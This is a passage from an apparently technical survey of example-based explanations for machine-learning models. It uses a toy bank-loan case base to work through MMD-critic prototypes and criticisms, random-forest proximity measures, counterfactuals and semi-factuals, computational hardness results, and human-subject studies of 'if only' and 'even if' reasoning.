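where *k*\* is a case's similarity to itself. For the bank's seven applicants the limit is 1/424, or about 0.002, and even the least similar pair, R4 and A3, is at 0.09. For a thousand applicants the limit is about one in a billion. A Gaussian kernel can always meet it if γ is large enough, but the kernel would then treat almost all different applicants as having nothing in common. Jitkrittum ends the derivation by asking what happens when *n* is very large. The guarantee seems to say little about how well the method works with a useful similarity measure, although the greedy search came close to the best pair here.

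### The witness function

The discrepancy is one number for the whole set, so it can't show where the prototypes fall short. The witness function does this for a single point *x*:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}k(x,x_i)-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}k(x,z_j)$$

The witness function subtracts a point's average similarity to the prototypes from its average similarity to the stored cases. A positive value means the stored cases are denser around the point than the prototypes are, and a negative value means the opposite. The discrepancy can also be defined as the largest difference between a function's average over the stored cases and its average over the prototypes, for any function in a certain class. The witness function gets its name because, apart from its scale, it is the function that gives this largest difference.

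| Stored case | Average similarity to all seven cases | Average similarity to R1 and A1 | Witness value |
|---|---|---|---|
| R3 (0,9) | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| A2 (4,8) | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| A3 (9,7) | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| R4 (2,0) | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| R2 (6,3) | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.00 |

R3 scores highest, so it is the criticism. R2 scores almost zero because it lies between the two prototypes. The prototypes score about −0.3, but MMD-critic does not select criticisms from among them.

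The formula can also be applied to a point outside the case base. Q scores −0.13, mostly because R1 is only one point away, so the prototypes represent this applicant well. MMD-critic does not score queries, and this example only illustrates what the number means. Q's score also isn't quite comparable with those of stored cases, because each stored case's similarity to itself raises its score. If the bank added Q to its files, Q's score would rise to −0.04, still on the well-represented side.

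### Keeping criticisms apart

If a data set has one large gap, the cases with the highest witness values may all come from it. MMD-critic therefore chooses the set of criticisms *C* that maximises

$$\sum_{l\in C}|f(x_l)|+\log\det K_{C,C}$$

where *K* is the table of similarities among the chosen criticisms. Its determinant shrinks towards zero as any two of them become alike, and the logarithm then becomes a large penalty. For two criticisms with a similarity of *s*, the second term is simply log(1 − *s*²).

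Suppose the bank wants two criticisms. MMD-critic chooses R3, who has almost no income, and A3, who has the highest income in the files. A2 has a higher witness value than A3 (0.103 against 0.095), but A2 is also the applicant most like R3. Their similarity of 0.20 would lower the pair's score by 0.039. A3 is less like R3, so choosing A3 lowers the score by only 0.010.

### Signed or absolute values

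Yampolsky and colleagues keep the witness function but replace the kernel with their random-forest similarity, and they choose prototypes by *k*-medoids or by density instead of by minimising the discrepancy. The density method picks the case with the highest total similarity to its nearest neighbours of the same class as a prototype, removes it and those neighbours, and repeats. In the bank example, with two neighbours, it too picks R1 and A1. Removing R1 and its neighbours R2 and R4 leaves only R3 among the refused applicants, so R3 would be the next prototype.

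They also describe no diversity term, and they choose the points with the highest signed value, whereas MMD-critic uses the absolute value. Both rules choose R3 in the table above. But with a Gaussian kernel, γ = 0.1 and the same two prototypes, R3 scores 0.17 and R2 scores −0.28, so the signed rule still chooses R3 while the absolute rule chooses R2.

The signed value fits the usual definition of a criticism better than the absolute value. A reader who sees R2 labelled a criticism will assume that the prototypes fail to represent it, but they represent it more heavily than any other applicant. Using the absolute value is still defensible, because R1 and A1 make applicants like R2 look more common than they are, which is also a mismatch between prototypes and data. A method that uses the absolute value should at least report the sign.

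### How the choice of prototypes changes the criticism

A criticism is defined relative to the prototypes, so adding a prototype can change which case is the criticism. The bank's criticism is different at each of the first three steps of the greedy search.

| Prototypes | Squared discrepancy | Criticism | Witness value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.65 | R4 | 0.13 |
| A1, R1 | 0.27 | R3 | 0.13 |
| A1, R1, R3 | 0.14 | A3 | 0.12 |

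In the third row, R3 has changed from a criticism to a prototype. Nothing about R3 itself is different, so "criticism" describes its place in a particular summary, not a lasting property of the applicant. The criticism can also change between prototype sets that are almost equally good. The pair R2 and A2 is slightly better, with a discrepancy only 0.004 lower, but choosing it would make R4 the criticism.

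Some methods require the user to choose the number of prototypes. *This part looks alike this* (2025) describes SM-A, which looks for typical cases in the similarity space of a tree ensemble, as one such method, and A-PETE as a successor that sets the number automatically. Yampolsky and colleagues choose the number that gives the best results when each new case takes the class of its nearest prototype. On handwritten 4s and 9s, this led to two prototypes, and the researchers suggested that criticisms might not be needed there.

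That does not follow, because classifying a case correctly is different from representing it. With R1 and A1 as prototypes, the nearest-prototype rule would wrongly approve R2 and R3, since both are closer to A1. Yet R2 has a witness value of zero and R3 has the highest. The rule classifies A2 and A3 correctly, but each has a witness value of 0.10.

Other methods treat the choice of prototypes as a covering problem. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) describes one by Bien and Tibshirani in which each prototype covers the cases within a fixed radius. The method tries to use few prototypes while leaving few cases uncovered by a prototype of their own class and few covered by a prototype of another class. With a radius of 4, R1 and A1 would cover every applicant with their own outcome except R3. Uncovered cases would be obvious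 candidates for criticisms, although the method was not designed to find them.

In *ProtoDash*, Gurumoorthy and colleagues (2017) give each prototype a weight that reflects its importance, and define a criticism as a prototype with a low weight. A criticism is therefore part of the summary, whereas in MMD-critic it is a case the summary left out. If the bank's prototypes are A1, R1 and R3, the weights that bring them closest to the data are 0.25, 0.23 and 0.19, so R3 is again the criticism. This definition avoids R3 switching categories when the bank adds a prototype, although R3's weight would still depend on the other members of the set.

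*MARGIN* (2017) also uses a discrepancy score, but it links similar cases in a graph and looks for places where the score varies sharply between neighbours. A classifier trained only on MARGIN's criticisms made significantly more errors on test data than one trained only on MMD-critic's. MARGIN's criticisms were evidently less like the rest of the data, but that doesn't make them more useful to a reader.

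### What a criticism may turn out to be

R3 might be a retired person who lives on savings and has always paid their bills, or a clerk may have left the income field blank, which the software read as zero. The witness value is 0.13 in both cases, so somebody has to look at the file to find out which is true.

Kim and colleagues hoped to find rare but valid cases. In their test on photographs of dogs, which Jitkrittum reproduces, the criticisms included dogs in costumes, which they called unusual but "potentially frequent". *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) applied MMD-critic to a standard set of small images and found criticisms such as aeroplanes on white backgrounds or with unusual shapes. These criticisms also help a viewer notice what the typical pictures share. Most of the typical pictures show a passenger plane in the sky, and somebody who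 saw only those pictures might not notice the sky, because all of them have it.

A single unusual case may not become a criticism. In a case base of seven, R3 is a seventh of the data, so its similarity to itself contributes 0.14 to its score. If the bank had a thousand copies of each of the other six applicants and only one R3, with the same two prototypes, R3's score would fall from 0.13 to 0.01, and A3 would be the criticism, at 0.12. The witness function depends on how many cases the prototypes miss, not only on how strange a case is. The diversity term has the opposite effect because it favours cases unlike the other criticisms, and Kim and colleagues did describe their criticisms among handwritten digits as outliers.

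Kim, Khanna and Agiollo (2025), in *SAMOSA*, looked for atypical cases for a different purpose, to decide which unlabelled images are worth paying a person to label. (Khanna also worked on MMD-critic, but the two Kims are different people.) The "atypical criticisms" they sought include white tigers, and kayaks in a class of ships made up mostly of ferries. A network often misclassifies such images with high confidence, so a method that selects only images the network is unsure about will miss them.

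*SAMOSA* therefore trains two copies of a network, one in the ordinary way and one with a method designed to make it more robust, and scores each image by how much their predictions differ. In the middle of training, images near the boundaries between classes scored highest. Late in training, the highest scores tended to go to images so atypical that learning them hardly improved the network's performance on new data. Whether a high atypicality score marks a useful exception can therefore depend on the stage of training. *SAMOSA* also recomputes its scores after each round of labelling, because new labelled examples change which of the remaining images are atypical. The bank would likewise have to reassess its criticisms as new applicants arrived.

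The basic witness function ignores outcomes, so it can miss labelling errors. If a clerk recorded R4 as approved, its score would stay at 0.07 as long as the prototypes did not change. Another version of MMD-critic counts two cases as similar only if they have the same label. With correct labels, this version gives R4 a score of 0.09, behind R3 at 0.13. With the clerk's error, R4 rises to 0.12 and overtakes R3, because it now looks like an approved applicant with scores of 2 and 0.

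Even then, the score doesn't distinguish an error from a genuine exception. Research on mislabelled images has the same difficulty. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) tracked a network's uncertainty about individual skin photographs during training. The curves were almost the same for a harmless mole mislabelled as melanoma and a difficult photograph of a mole with the right label. *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (2025) has more success by counting how often the model's prediction disagrees with the label throughout training. Easy cases get high counts if their labels are wrong and low counts if they are right. But difficult cases end up in the middle, and criticisms are likely to include many of these. The count could help a bank decide which files to check first, but it would not show whether a difficult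 case is mislabelled.

### Under-represented groups

If R3 is a retired person, the bank may have other retired customers whom its prototypes also fail to represent. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that prototypes drawn mostly from the majority may be uninformative for people in minority groups, or hard for them to relate to. The argument is reasonable, but they offer no experiment that tests it. The study they cite on whether prototypes and criticisms represent every group is about influence functions, which estimate how much each training case affected a model.

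The idea of a typical person is open to question. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026), a study of programs that score how well an image matches a description, accepts that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. For people, it avoids calling any identity more typical than another and refers instead to associations that are over-represented in the data. The same caution applies to a bank, because A1 is typical of the people the bank has lent to, and past lending decisions affected who those people were.

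Criticisms are supposed to show whom the prototypes miss. They work for a group that is large enough, but they can miss a very small one, such as the single R3 among the bank's thousands of customers. The discrepancy gives every stored case equal weight, so leaving out a very small group barely increases it. The witness function uses the same weights, so that group's members also get low scores. A small minority can therefore be missing from both the prototypes and the criticisms, and a reader who trusts the criticisms to reveal every gap will be misled.

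Research on clustering has more direct remedies. *Fair Center Clustering in Sliding Windows* (2025) argues that cluster centres used to summarise a population should represent it fairly with respect to attributes such as ethnicity or gender. *Improved Streaming Algorithm for Fair $k$-Center Clustering* (2025) does this by limiting how many centres may come from each group, which stops the majority from taking every place. It also minimises the largest distance from any case to its nearest centre, whereas *k*-medoids minimises the total distance. With R1 and A1 as centres, R3 is 7.2 away from the nearer one. If the bank used the new objective and ignored groups, it would choose R2 and either A2 or R3, and every case would be within 5 of a centre.

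Both remedies have drawbacks. The bank can limit the number of prototypes from each group only if it knows who belongs to which group, and it may not have that information or be allowed to use it. Minimising the largest distance doesn't require this information, but the result depends heavily on extreme cases, including any that are mistakes. If R3's income is a blank field, for example, a data-entry error would influence which applicants the bank chooses as typical.

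### The data or the model?

The basic form of MMD-critic never runs the bank's model. If the bank replaced its model with one that approved everybody, the greedy search would still choose A1 and R1, and the witness function would still choose R3. Poché and colleagues point out that most methods also select prototypes without using the model. They report that distances between input features reflect the data more than how the model works.

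The similarity measure can be based on the bank's model, so that it compares applicants by their totals and treats R2 and R3 as identical. If R1 and A1 stay as the prototypes, R2 and R3 tie for the highest witness value, at 0.15. R3 stood out before because of its strange combination of no income and excellent credit, but the totals don't reflect that combination. Now a group of applicants who narrowly missed approval stands out instead.

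Both answers are correct, but they suit different questions. A bank that wants to know what kinds of people are in its files should compare their scores, while one that wants to know which applicants its model treats differently from typical ones should compare them as the model does. Yampolsky and colleagues' forest similarity makes the second kind of comparison. *Alike Parts* (2026) falls between the two, adding the importance of each feature to the rule for selecting prototypes. This gave more varied prototypes. They also tended to reproduce the model's predictions more faithfully, but that improvement was not statistically significant (*p* ≈ 0.068).

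Comparing images almost always requires a model, because comparing pixels works poorly. *Model Criticism in Latent Space* notes that the witness function is hard to estimate when each case has many features, and that Lloyd and Ghahramani recommended reducing the number of features first. For the dog photographs, Kim and colleagues described each image by 2,048 numbers taken from a neural network. Jitkrittum fairly asks how much the results depend on that network, since another one might not have separated the dogs in costumes from the rest.

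A criticism of the data can be mistaken for a finding about a classifier. The 2021 survey concludes from the aeroplanes on white backgrounds that the sky background is important for the plane. MMD-critic can support the claim that most of the aeroplane pictures have sky in them, but finding out whether a classifier relies on the sky would require running it on the criticisms and checking whether it still recognises the planes.

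## How do the three kinds differ when computed on the same data?

Researchers have mostly studied counterfactuals, semi-factuals and criticisms separately, on different data and with different measures of similarity. The exception is a 2024 study in which Yampolsky and colleagues retrieved all three, along with prototypes, from the same data sets using one similarity measure. They used the simplest definition of each kind. A counterfactual was the nearest case with a different outcome, a semi-factual was the furthest case with the same outcome, and a criticism was the case with the highest witness value.

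### Similarity from shared leaves

In the random forests being explained, each tree sorts a case by a series of yes-or-no questions until it reaches a final group, or leaf, and the trees then vote on the outcome. The original measure of similarity between two cases, called proximity, is the share of trees in which they reach the same leaf. Their distance is one minus their proximity.

This measure exaggerates the differences between cases with different outcomes. Each tree trains on a random sample of the cases and usually keeps splitting them until every leaf contains only one outcome. Two cases in that sample with different outcomes then can't share a leaf, even if the forest can't reliably distinguish them. *Geometry- and Accuracy-Preserving Random Forest Proximities* (Rhodes, Cutler and Moon, 2022) shows this on a set of sonar readings. The forest misclassified almost 16% of the cases,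 but a map based on the original proximities separated the two classes almost perfectly. The flaw especially matters for counterfactuals because they always have a different outcome from the query.

The measure that Rhodes and colleagues propose instead, RF-GAP, uses only the trees that did not train on the query. Yampolsky and colleagues adopt it:

$$p(i,j)=\frac{1}{|S_i|}\sum_{t\in S_i}\frac{c_j(t)}{m_i(t)}$$

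Here *S*ᵢ is the set of trees that did not train on case *i*, *m*ᵢ(*t*) is the number of training cases in *i*'s leaf in tree *t*, and *c*ⱼ(*t*) is how many of those are copies of case *j* (a random sample can include the same case twice). Each tree contributes a total proximity of one, divided among the training cases in the query's leaf. Rhodes and colleagues prove that weighting the stored cases' votes on the query's outcome by these proximities gives the forest's own prediction. On 19 data sets, the two predictions matched almost exactly, differing only because of random tie-breaking.

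Suppose the bank replaced its model with a forest of three trees, each trained on part of the case base.

| Tree | Cases left out | Rule | Training cases in Q's leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R4 | Refuse if credit record is below 4; otherwise refuse if income is below 2 | R1, R2 |
| 2 | A2 | Refuse if income is below 3; otherwise refuse if credit record is below 4 | R1, R2 |
| 3 | R1, R2 | Refuse if income is below 3 | A1, A2, A3 |

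Two of the three trees classify Q as refused. R1 and R2 each have a proximity of 1/3 to Q, the three approved applicants have 1/9 each, and R3 and R4 have zero. The refused applicants therefore have two thirds of the weight, which matches the trees' vote. But the measure doesn't pick out one counterfactual, because all three approved applicants are tied at a distance of 0.89, or one semi-factual, because R3 and R4 are tied at 1. A real forest has hundreds of trees, which would separate most of the near cases, but cases that never share a leaf with the query would still be tied at a distance of 1.

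### The data and the metrics

Four of the data sets are public: 393 diabetes cases, 2,002 blood alcohol cases, a German credit data set, and handwritten 4s and 9s. The fifth describes 4,002 investment funds, which the forest classified as large blend, large value or large growth. On the public data, Yampolsky and colleagues used every case as a query and averaged the results over five splits.

The forests' F1 scores, which combine two kinds of accuracy and have a maximum of 1, were 0.99 for the digits and 0.98 for blood alcohol, but only 0.76 for diabetes and 0.67 for German credit. The study gives no score for the funds forest, so it is unclear how good the model behind those explanations was.

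Most of the metrics apply to more than one kind of explanation, but a high value isn't always good.

| Metric | Counterfactual | Semi-factual | Criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the query | Low | High | Not used |
| Sparsity (1 divided by the number of features that differ) | High | High | Not used |
| Distance from the data (to the nearest training case) | Low | Low | High |
| Outlier score (how unlike its own class a case is) | Low | Low | High |
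| Robustness (how sharply the model's output changes nearby) | Low | Low | Not used |

The semi-factuals were further from their queries than the counterfactuals in all five data sets. This was expected, because the method picks the furthest case as the semi-factual and the nearest as the counterfactual, so the difference is little evidence of their quality.

Distance from the data is more informative, since the definitions don't fix it in advance. (As printed, the formula would give zero for every stored case, because each is its own nearest training case. Presumably the program usually skipped the case itself, although the zero for the fund prototypes suggests that it did not do so there.)

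| Distance from the data | Prototypes | Counterfactuals | Semi-factuals | Criticisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Blood alcohol | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| German credit | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Digits | 0.07 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Funds | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

Yampolsky and colleagues note that criticisms lie further from the data than prototypes, as they wanted. But criticisms should be the furthest of all, and they are closer than the semi-factuals in every data set. Counterfactuals are closer to the data than semi-factuals for diabetes, German credit and, narrowly, the funds, but much further away for blood alcohol and the digits. Yampolsky and colleagues don't explain this reversal. They say that both kinds lie far from the data because they approximate the decision boundary, which is reasonable for the nearest unlike neighbour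 but not for the furthest like neighbour. In the three-tree forest, for example, R4 is tied for furthest, and all three trees classify it as refused.

These comparisons assume that all the figures use the same distance. Yampolsky and colleagues calculated the distance-based metrics with both RF-GAP and Euclidean distance to avoid favouring one measure, but they print only one set of results for the public data and do not say which. They also report diversity, the average distance between explanations of the same kind. Many of the diversity values are between 3 and 5, but RF-GAP distances cannot exceed 1, so this metric must use another distance or another formula.

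The robustness scores are also difficult to interpret. Each score is the change in the model's output divided by the size of the change in the input. A forest's output jumps at each split, so the score can be very large when two points lie close together on opposite sides of a split. Counterfactuals scored better than semi-factuals on three of the five data sets, which is only a weak pattern.

The study's evidence is stronger for the forest's measure of similarity, at least for choosing prototypes. When each new case took the class of its nearest prototype, *k*-medoids prototypes chosen with RF-GAP reached an average F1 of 0.780, compared with 0.683 for Euclidean distance. The original shared-leaf measure reached 0.778, so RF-GAP's improvements to it made almost no difference. The study does not report this comparison for counterfactuals or semi-factuals.

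### Are the explanations sparse?

Yampolsky and colleagues say that counterfactuals and semi-factuals both change few features, especially in the diabetes and blood alcohol data, but dividing 1 by their sparsity scores gives a different impression.

| Data set | Number of features | Differ in the counterfactual | Differ in the semi-factual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 7.4 | 7.9 |
| Blood alcohol | 5 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
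| German credit | 20 | 8.5 | 14.5 |
| Digits | Probably 64 | 37.6 | 39.1 |
| Funds | Up to 373 | 55 | 68 |

These figures are lower bounds on the average number of differences, because averaging the reciprocals gives extra weight to cases with few differences. The diabetes semi-factuals score 0.127, and the worst possible score with eight features is 0.125. If they all differ from their queries on seven or eight features, about 91% differ on all eight. Diabetes scores higher than German credit only because it has fewer features to change. Only the blood alcohol counterfactuals come close to Keane and Smyth's limit of two changes for a "good" counterfactual.

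Aryal and Keane want a semi-factual to persuade people that a particular feature matters less than they thought. A case that differs on all eight features can't do that.

The funds figures need explaining because the study describes only 14 numerical and 2 categorical variables. *Quantifying Outlierness of Funds from their Categories using Supervised Similarity* (Desai, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which used the same kind of data, probably explains them. In that paper, the 16 variables are groups of features, such as the percentage of a fund invested in each country, with 373 features in total.

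The two funds scores also match 1/68 and 1/55 to the precision printed. An average over thousands of queries would be unlikely to give two such exact fractions. According to the study, the query points for the funds were chosen at random, so these figures may describe a single fund.

Harvey, Feng and colleagues (2025), one of whom also co-wrote the earlier paper, address this problem for counterfactuals in *Interpretable Model-Aware Counterfactual Explanations for Random Forest*. They acknowledge that a retrieved counterfactual may differ from the query so much, on so many features, that it is of little use, so they draw a straight line from the query to the counterfactual and count the splits it crosses in each tree. In the three-tree forest, the line from Q to A1 crosses the credit-record split in trees 1 and 2 but no income split. The explanation can therefore say that the credit record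 should be higher and leave out that A1 also has a higher income than Q.

When the nearest counterfactual is too far away, Harvey and colleagues move towards it through a series of nearby cases, each with a better predicted outcome than the last. They tested the method on handwritten digits and German credit data and reported sparser explanations than those from Shapley values, the basis of SHAP. Neither technique helps with semi-factuals in the same way, because a line between two cases with the same outcome does not have to cross any split that affects the decision.

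### How far away is the furthest case?

The average distance from a query to its semi-factual was above 0.99 in all five data sets, and 0.999995 for blood alcohol. This suggests that for most queries the furthest case probably never shares a leaf with the query and is tied with others at a distance of 1, so which one the user sees depends on how the program breaks ties. This is an inference, since the study doesn't report how many ties there were or how they were broken. But ties are likely in a large data set, because a query can share leaves with only a limited number of cases.

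The funds semi-factual, at a distance of 0.9998, is about as far from the query as an average fund. Rhodes and colleagues prove that a case's proximities to all the others sum to one, so among 4,002 funds the average proximity is about 0.00025 and the average distance is about 0.9998.

The same calculation makes the counterfactual look better. Its proximity is 0.0092, more than 30 times the average, even though its distance of 0.9908 is close to 0.9998. Harvey and colleagues make such differences visible by defining distance as 1 divided by proximity (averaged over both directions). Their definition also puts cases that never share a leaf at an infinite distance, which is harmless when looking for the nearest case but leaves the furthest cases tied.

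### When the semi-factual is also the criticism

The funds data show another problem with choosing the furthest case. The outlier score divides the number of cases in a class by the sum of a case's squared proximities to them, so a high score means that a case has little in common with its class. Criticisms scored 5,105, semi-factuals 4,944, counterfactuals 373 and prototypes 40. By this measure, the semi-factuals are almost as unusual as the criticisms, although under the study's criteria semi-factuals should score low and criticisms high. The study reports no outlier scores for semi-factuals on the other four data sets, and a single query may account for this result.

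Still, the loan example suggests that it is not a coincidence. With the original two-number model and Euclidean distance, R3 is both the refused applicant furthest from Q and, when R1 and A1 are the prototypes, the criticism. The outlier score in the following table uses the similarity 1/(1 + distance) in place of a forest's proximity.

| Case | Role | Distance from Q | Distance to nearest other case | Outlier score |
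|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (6,5) | Counterfactual | 2.83 | 2.00 | 32 |
| R3 (0,9) | Furthest same-outcome case and criticism | 7.21 | 4.12 | 122 |
| R2 (6,3) | Semi-factual with one key feature | 2.00 | 2.00 | 30 |
| R1 (4,2) | Prototype | 1.00 | 1.00 or 2.24, with or without Q | 23 |

R3 is also the furthest refused applicant from R1, R2 and R4. If most members of a class resemble one another, the same outlier is likely to be the furthest from each of them. When that happens, an explanation that is supposed to depend on the query hardly does. R2, the semi-factual that changes only income, has a low outlier score and a witness value of zero, so the overlap comes from the "furthest case" definition, not from semi-factuals in general.

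R3 is both the semi-factual and the criticism. It shows how different from Q an applicant can be and still be refused, and it also shows whom the typical applicants fail to represent. The semi-factual and the criticism can each change without the other. If the query were an approved applicant with scores of (6,6), the semi-factual would be A3, the furthest case with the same outcome, but R3 would still be the criticism. If the bank added R3 to its prototypes, the criticism would become A3, but R3 would still be the semi-factual because it would still be the furthest refused applicant from Q.

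R3's isolation makes it worth showing as a criticism but weakens it as a semi-factual, because an applicant can reasonably object that R3 is a strange case. R3 may even be an error in the data. Desai and colleagues developed their version of the outlier score to find funds that do not fit their official category, which may rest partly on information the fund managers supplied themselves. A fund in the wrong category could be the furthest "same-outcome" case for many queries because its recorded outcome is wrong.

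### The cost of finding the best possible case

Every explanation in the random-forest study is a stored case. A program that can also invent cases has far more candidates, and finding the best one can take an impractical amount of time. Artelt and colleagues collected the known results on this problem in January 2026. The results for semi-factuals cover two of the rival definitions: the largest change that keeps the outcome, and the smallest set of features that guarantees it.

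| Model | Counterfactual with the smallest change | Semi-factual with the largest change | Semi-factual from the smallest sufficient set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron (a weighted sum with a cut-off) | Tractable | Tractable | Tractable |
| Decision tree | Tractable | Tractable | Tractable |
| Neural network (ReLU) | NP-complete | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Nearest neighbours, yes-or-no features | NP-complete | No result listed | NP-hard |
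| Tree ensembles, including random forests | NP-hard | No result listed | Dᵖ-complete |

A problem is tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose "yes" answers a computer can check quickly, and NP-hard problems are at least as hard. No known method solves every instance of these problems quickly, and most researchers believe none exists. The class Dᵖ combines two such questions, and Σ₂ᵖ is probably harder still. The bank's original model is a perceptron, so its best counterfactual is easy to find. Finding the best counterfactual is also easy for a single tree, but could be intractable for a forest.

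The definition of an explanation can affect how hard it is to compute as much as its kind does. For a neural network, the counterfactual and the largest-change semi-factual are in the same class of difficulty, while the smallest sufficient set is probably harder. A program can check a counterfactual by running the model once, but to check a sufficient set, it has to confirm that no combination of values for the remaining features would change the outcome.

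Artelt and colleagues prove that finding a nearly optimal counterfactual can be as hard as finding the best one. Their result concerns the formula of Wachter and colleagues, which adds the error in the output to a penalty for changing the input. It applies to neural networks with one hidden layer, sums of decision trees, and nearest-neighbour models, all with yes-or-no features. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee an answer within even an exponentially large factor of the best.

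The proof starts from 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem that asks whether any assignment of true-or-false variables satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition involves three variables. Artelt and colleagues build a model whose output is 0 if an assignment satisfies every condition and at least *M* otherwise, then ask for a counterfactual with an output of 0. If the conditions can all hold together, the best answer is penalized only for the features it changes. Any answer that breaks a condition has a penalty of at least *M*², and they set *M* high enough to put this outside the permitted factor of the best answer's penalty. An algorithm that stayed within that factor would therefore find a satisfying assignment whenever one exists, which would solve 3-SAT.

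In this construction, the hard part is finding any input that gives the desired output, however distant. A bank that has approved even one applicant has such an input. If all features are yes-or-no and distance is the number of features changed, that applicant differs from Q on at most *d* features, where *d* is the total number, and the best counterfactual differs on at least one. The stored case therefore needs at most *d* times as many changes as the best counterfactual. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers models that come without a known example of the desired outcome. The guarantee is weak, though, because with 20 features a retrieved counterfactual could change all 20 when changing one would be enough.

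### Searching the case base instead

Retrieval avoids these hardness results because the candidates are already listed. Poché and colleagues define stored and generated explanations with the same two formulas and change only the set of cases searched. When that set is the case base, the simplest method calculates the distance from the query to every stored case, then keeps the nearest case with a different outcome and the furthest with the same outcome. For the funds, that takes about 4,000 comparisons per query. Poché and colleagues warn that this can be too slow for very large data sets, though faster search techniques exist.

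Criticisms need more comparisons, because a witness value depends on a case's similarity to every other stored case. The 4,002 funds make about eight million pairs. But the bank would calculate their similarities once for everybody, and could reuse them if it changed the prototypes.

The contrast is clearest for a nearest-neighbour model. Finding the nearest stored case with a different outcome takes one pass through the cases, but finding the smallest change that would alter the model's prediction is NP-complete when the features are yes-or-no, as Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*. With numerical features, they show that the problem is still NP-complete if the distance is the sum of the absolute differences, but tractable with Euclidean distance if the number of voting neighbours is fixed.

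These results describe the worst case, and most assume yes-or-no features. Artelt and colleagues point out that little is known about numerical features, and that no one has yet shown whether good semi-factuals are also hard to approximate. The worst case may not arise in practice. Barceló and colleagues used standard solvers on models with a single nearest neighbour and found explanations in under two minutes for data with hundreds of features and thousands of cases, even for the NP-hard problems. In one example, changing 13 of an image's 784 pixels made the model classify a 4 as a 9. In the random-forest study, the stored counterfactuals for 4s and 9s differed from their queries on about 38 pixels or more, probably out of only 64.

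## What do people learn from each kind of explanation?

A program can calculate an explanation's distance, sparsity and plausibility, but only an experiment with people can show whether the explanation teaches them anything. Such experiments are uncommon. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of 127 papers on counterfactual explanations, of which only 36 evaluated anything with users and 7% compared rival algorithms. Some experiments ask people whether an explanation is convincing or useful, while others test whether people can predict the system's decisions after seeing it.

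### Causes and regrets

Psychologists compared "if only" with "even if" before AI researchers did. McCloy and Byrne (2002), in *Semifactual "even if" thinking*, gave 367 students a story about an Olympic runner who sprains an ankle the day before a race and must choose between two legal painkillers. The runner takes the older drug, whose known side effects include nausea and drowsiness, feels ill during the race, and comes fourth, missing bronze by a tenth of a second. The students rated from 1 to 9 how much the choice of drug had led to the runner not winning a medal.

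Before giving their ratings, about a third of the students completed a thought beginning "if only", a third completed one beginning "even if", and the rest did neither. The story also had three versions. In one, the runner learns that athletes who took the newer drug had no side effects. In another, those athletes had the same side effects. The third doesn't mention the other athletes.

| What the students did or read | Average causal rating |
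|---|---|
| Completed an "if only" thought | 5.23 |
| Completed an "even if" thought | 4.82 |
| Completed no thought | 5.67 |
| Read that the newer drug had no side effects | 6.23 |
| Read that the newer drug had the same side effects | 4.26 |
| Read nothing about the newer drug's effects | 5.25 |

McCloy and Byrne state in their abstract that "if only" thoughts lead people to judge an event more causal and "even if" thoughts lead them to judge it less causal. An earlier conference paper on this work, *Thinking about What Might Have Been*, makes the same claim, and Aryal and Keane repeat it in their 2023 survey. But when students completed the thoughts themselves, only "even if" thoughts reliably changed the rating, lowering it compared with no thought. The average rating after "if only" thoughts was slightly lower than with no thought, but not reliably so. McCloy and Byrne suggest that the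 students' "if only" thoughts may have covered other events, such as the accident in training, while the question was only about the drug.

What the students read about the newer drug had a clearer effect, of about one point in each direction. Reading is also closer to how a bank explains a decision, because the bank tells applicants what would have happened and doesn't ask them to imagine it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a counterfactual can strengthen a belief about a cause and that a semi-factual can weaken it, but it doesn't show that people end up with the right belief.

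Regret followed the same pattern. The students' average regret about the choice was 5.73 when they knew nothing about the newer drug's effects, 6.78 when it had no side effects and 4.08 when it had the same side effects. A semi-factual may therefore reduce people's regret about a decision even if they learn little from it about how to change that decision.

In a second experiment, McCloy and Byrne used stories such as one about a man who has an allergic reaction to an ice-cream sundae and could have ordered other desserts. People's "if only" sentences focused on choices that would have prevented the outcome, and their "even if" sentences focused on choices that would not have. People therefore seem to know what each form is for without training, which is one reason to expect them to understand such explanations from a machine.

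Aryal and Keane also credit Green (2008) with showing that semi-factuals can dissuade people from acting. In one of Green's experiments, people imagined a future state of affairs, gave their arguments, and decided what share of a budget should go to research on genetically modified crops. If their arguments included a dissuasive one, the persuasive ones made no difference. This result is about arguments against a policy, so it applies to "even if" explanations only if they work as arguments of that kind.

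### Do stronger precedents convince people?

The early tests in case-based reasoning measured persuasion. According to Gates and Leake, the first was by Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey in 2003. Its 37 participants judged how convincing they found predictions of whether drinkers were over the driving limit. Each prediction came with a similar past case, a rule or no explanation. Predictions were clearly more convincing with a case than with a rule. This supports showing people a case, but doesn't establish which case to show.

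Doyle, Cunningham and Walsh studied this question in 2006 in three fields: bronchiolitis, blood alcohol and an "e-clinic". In one study, 106 experts judged their confidence in the system and whether its explanatory case was appropriate. In another, 14 experts judged whether the nearest neighbour or an a fortiori case better explained the decision. Gates, Leake and Wilkerson report in *Cases are King* that participants found cases useful in all three fields but favoured the a fortiori case only for bronchiolitis.

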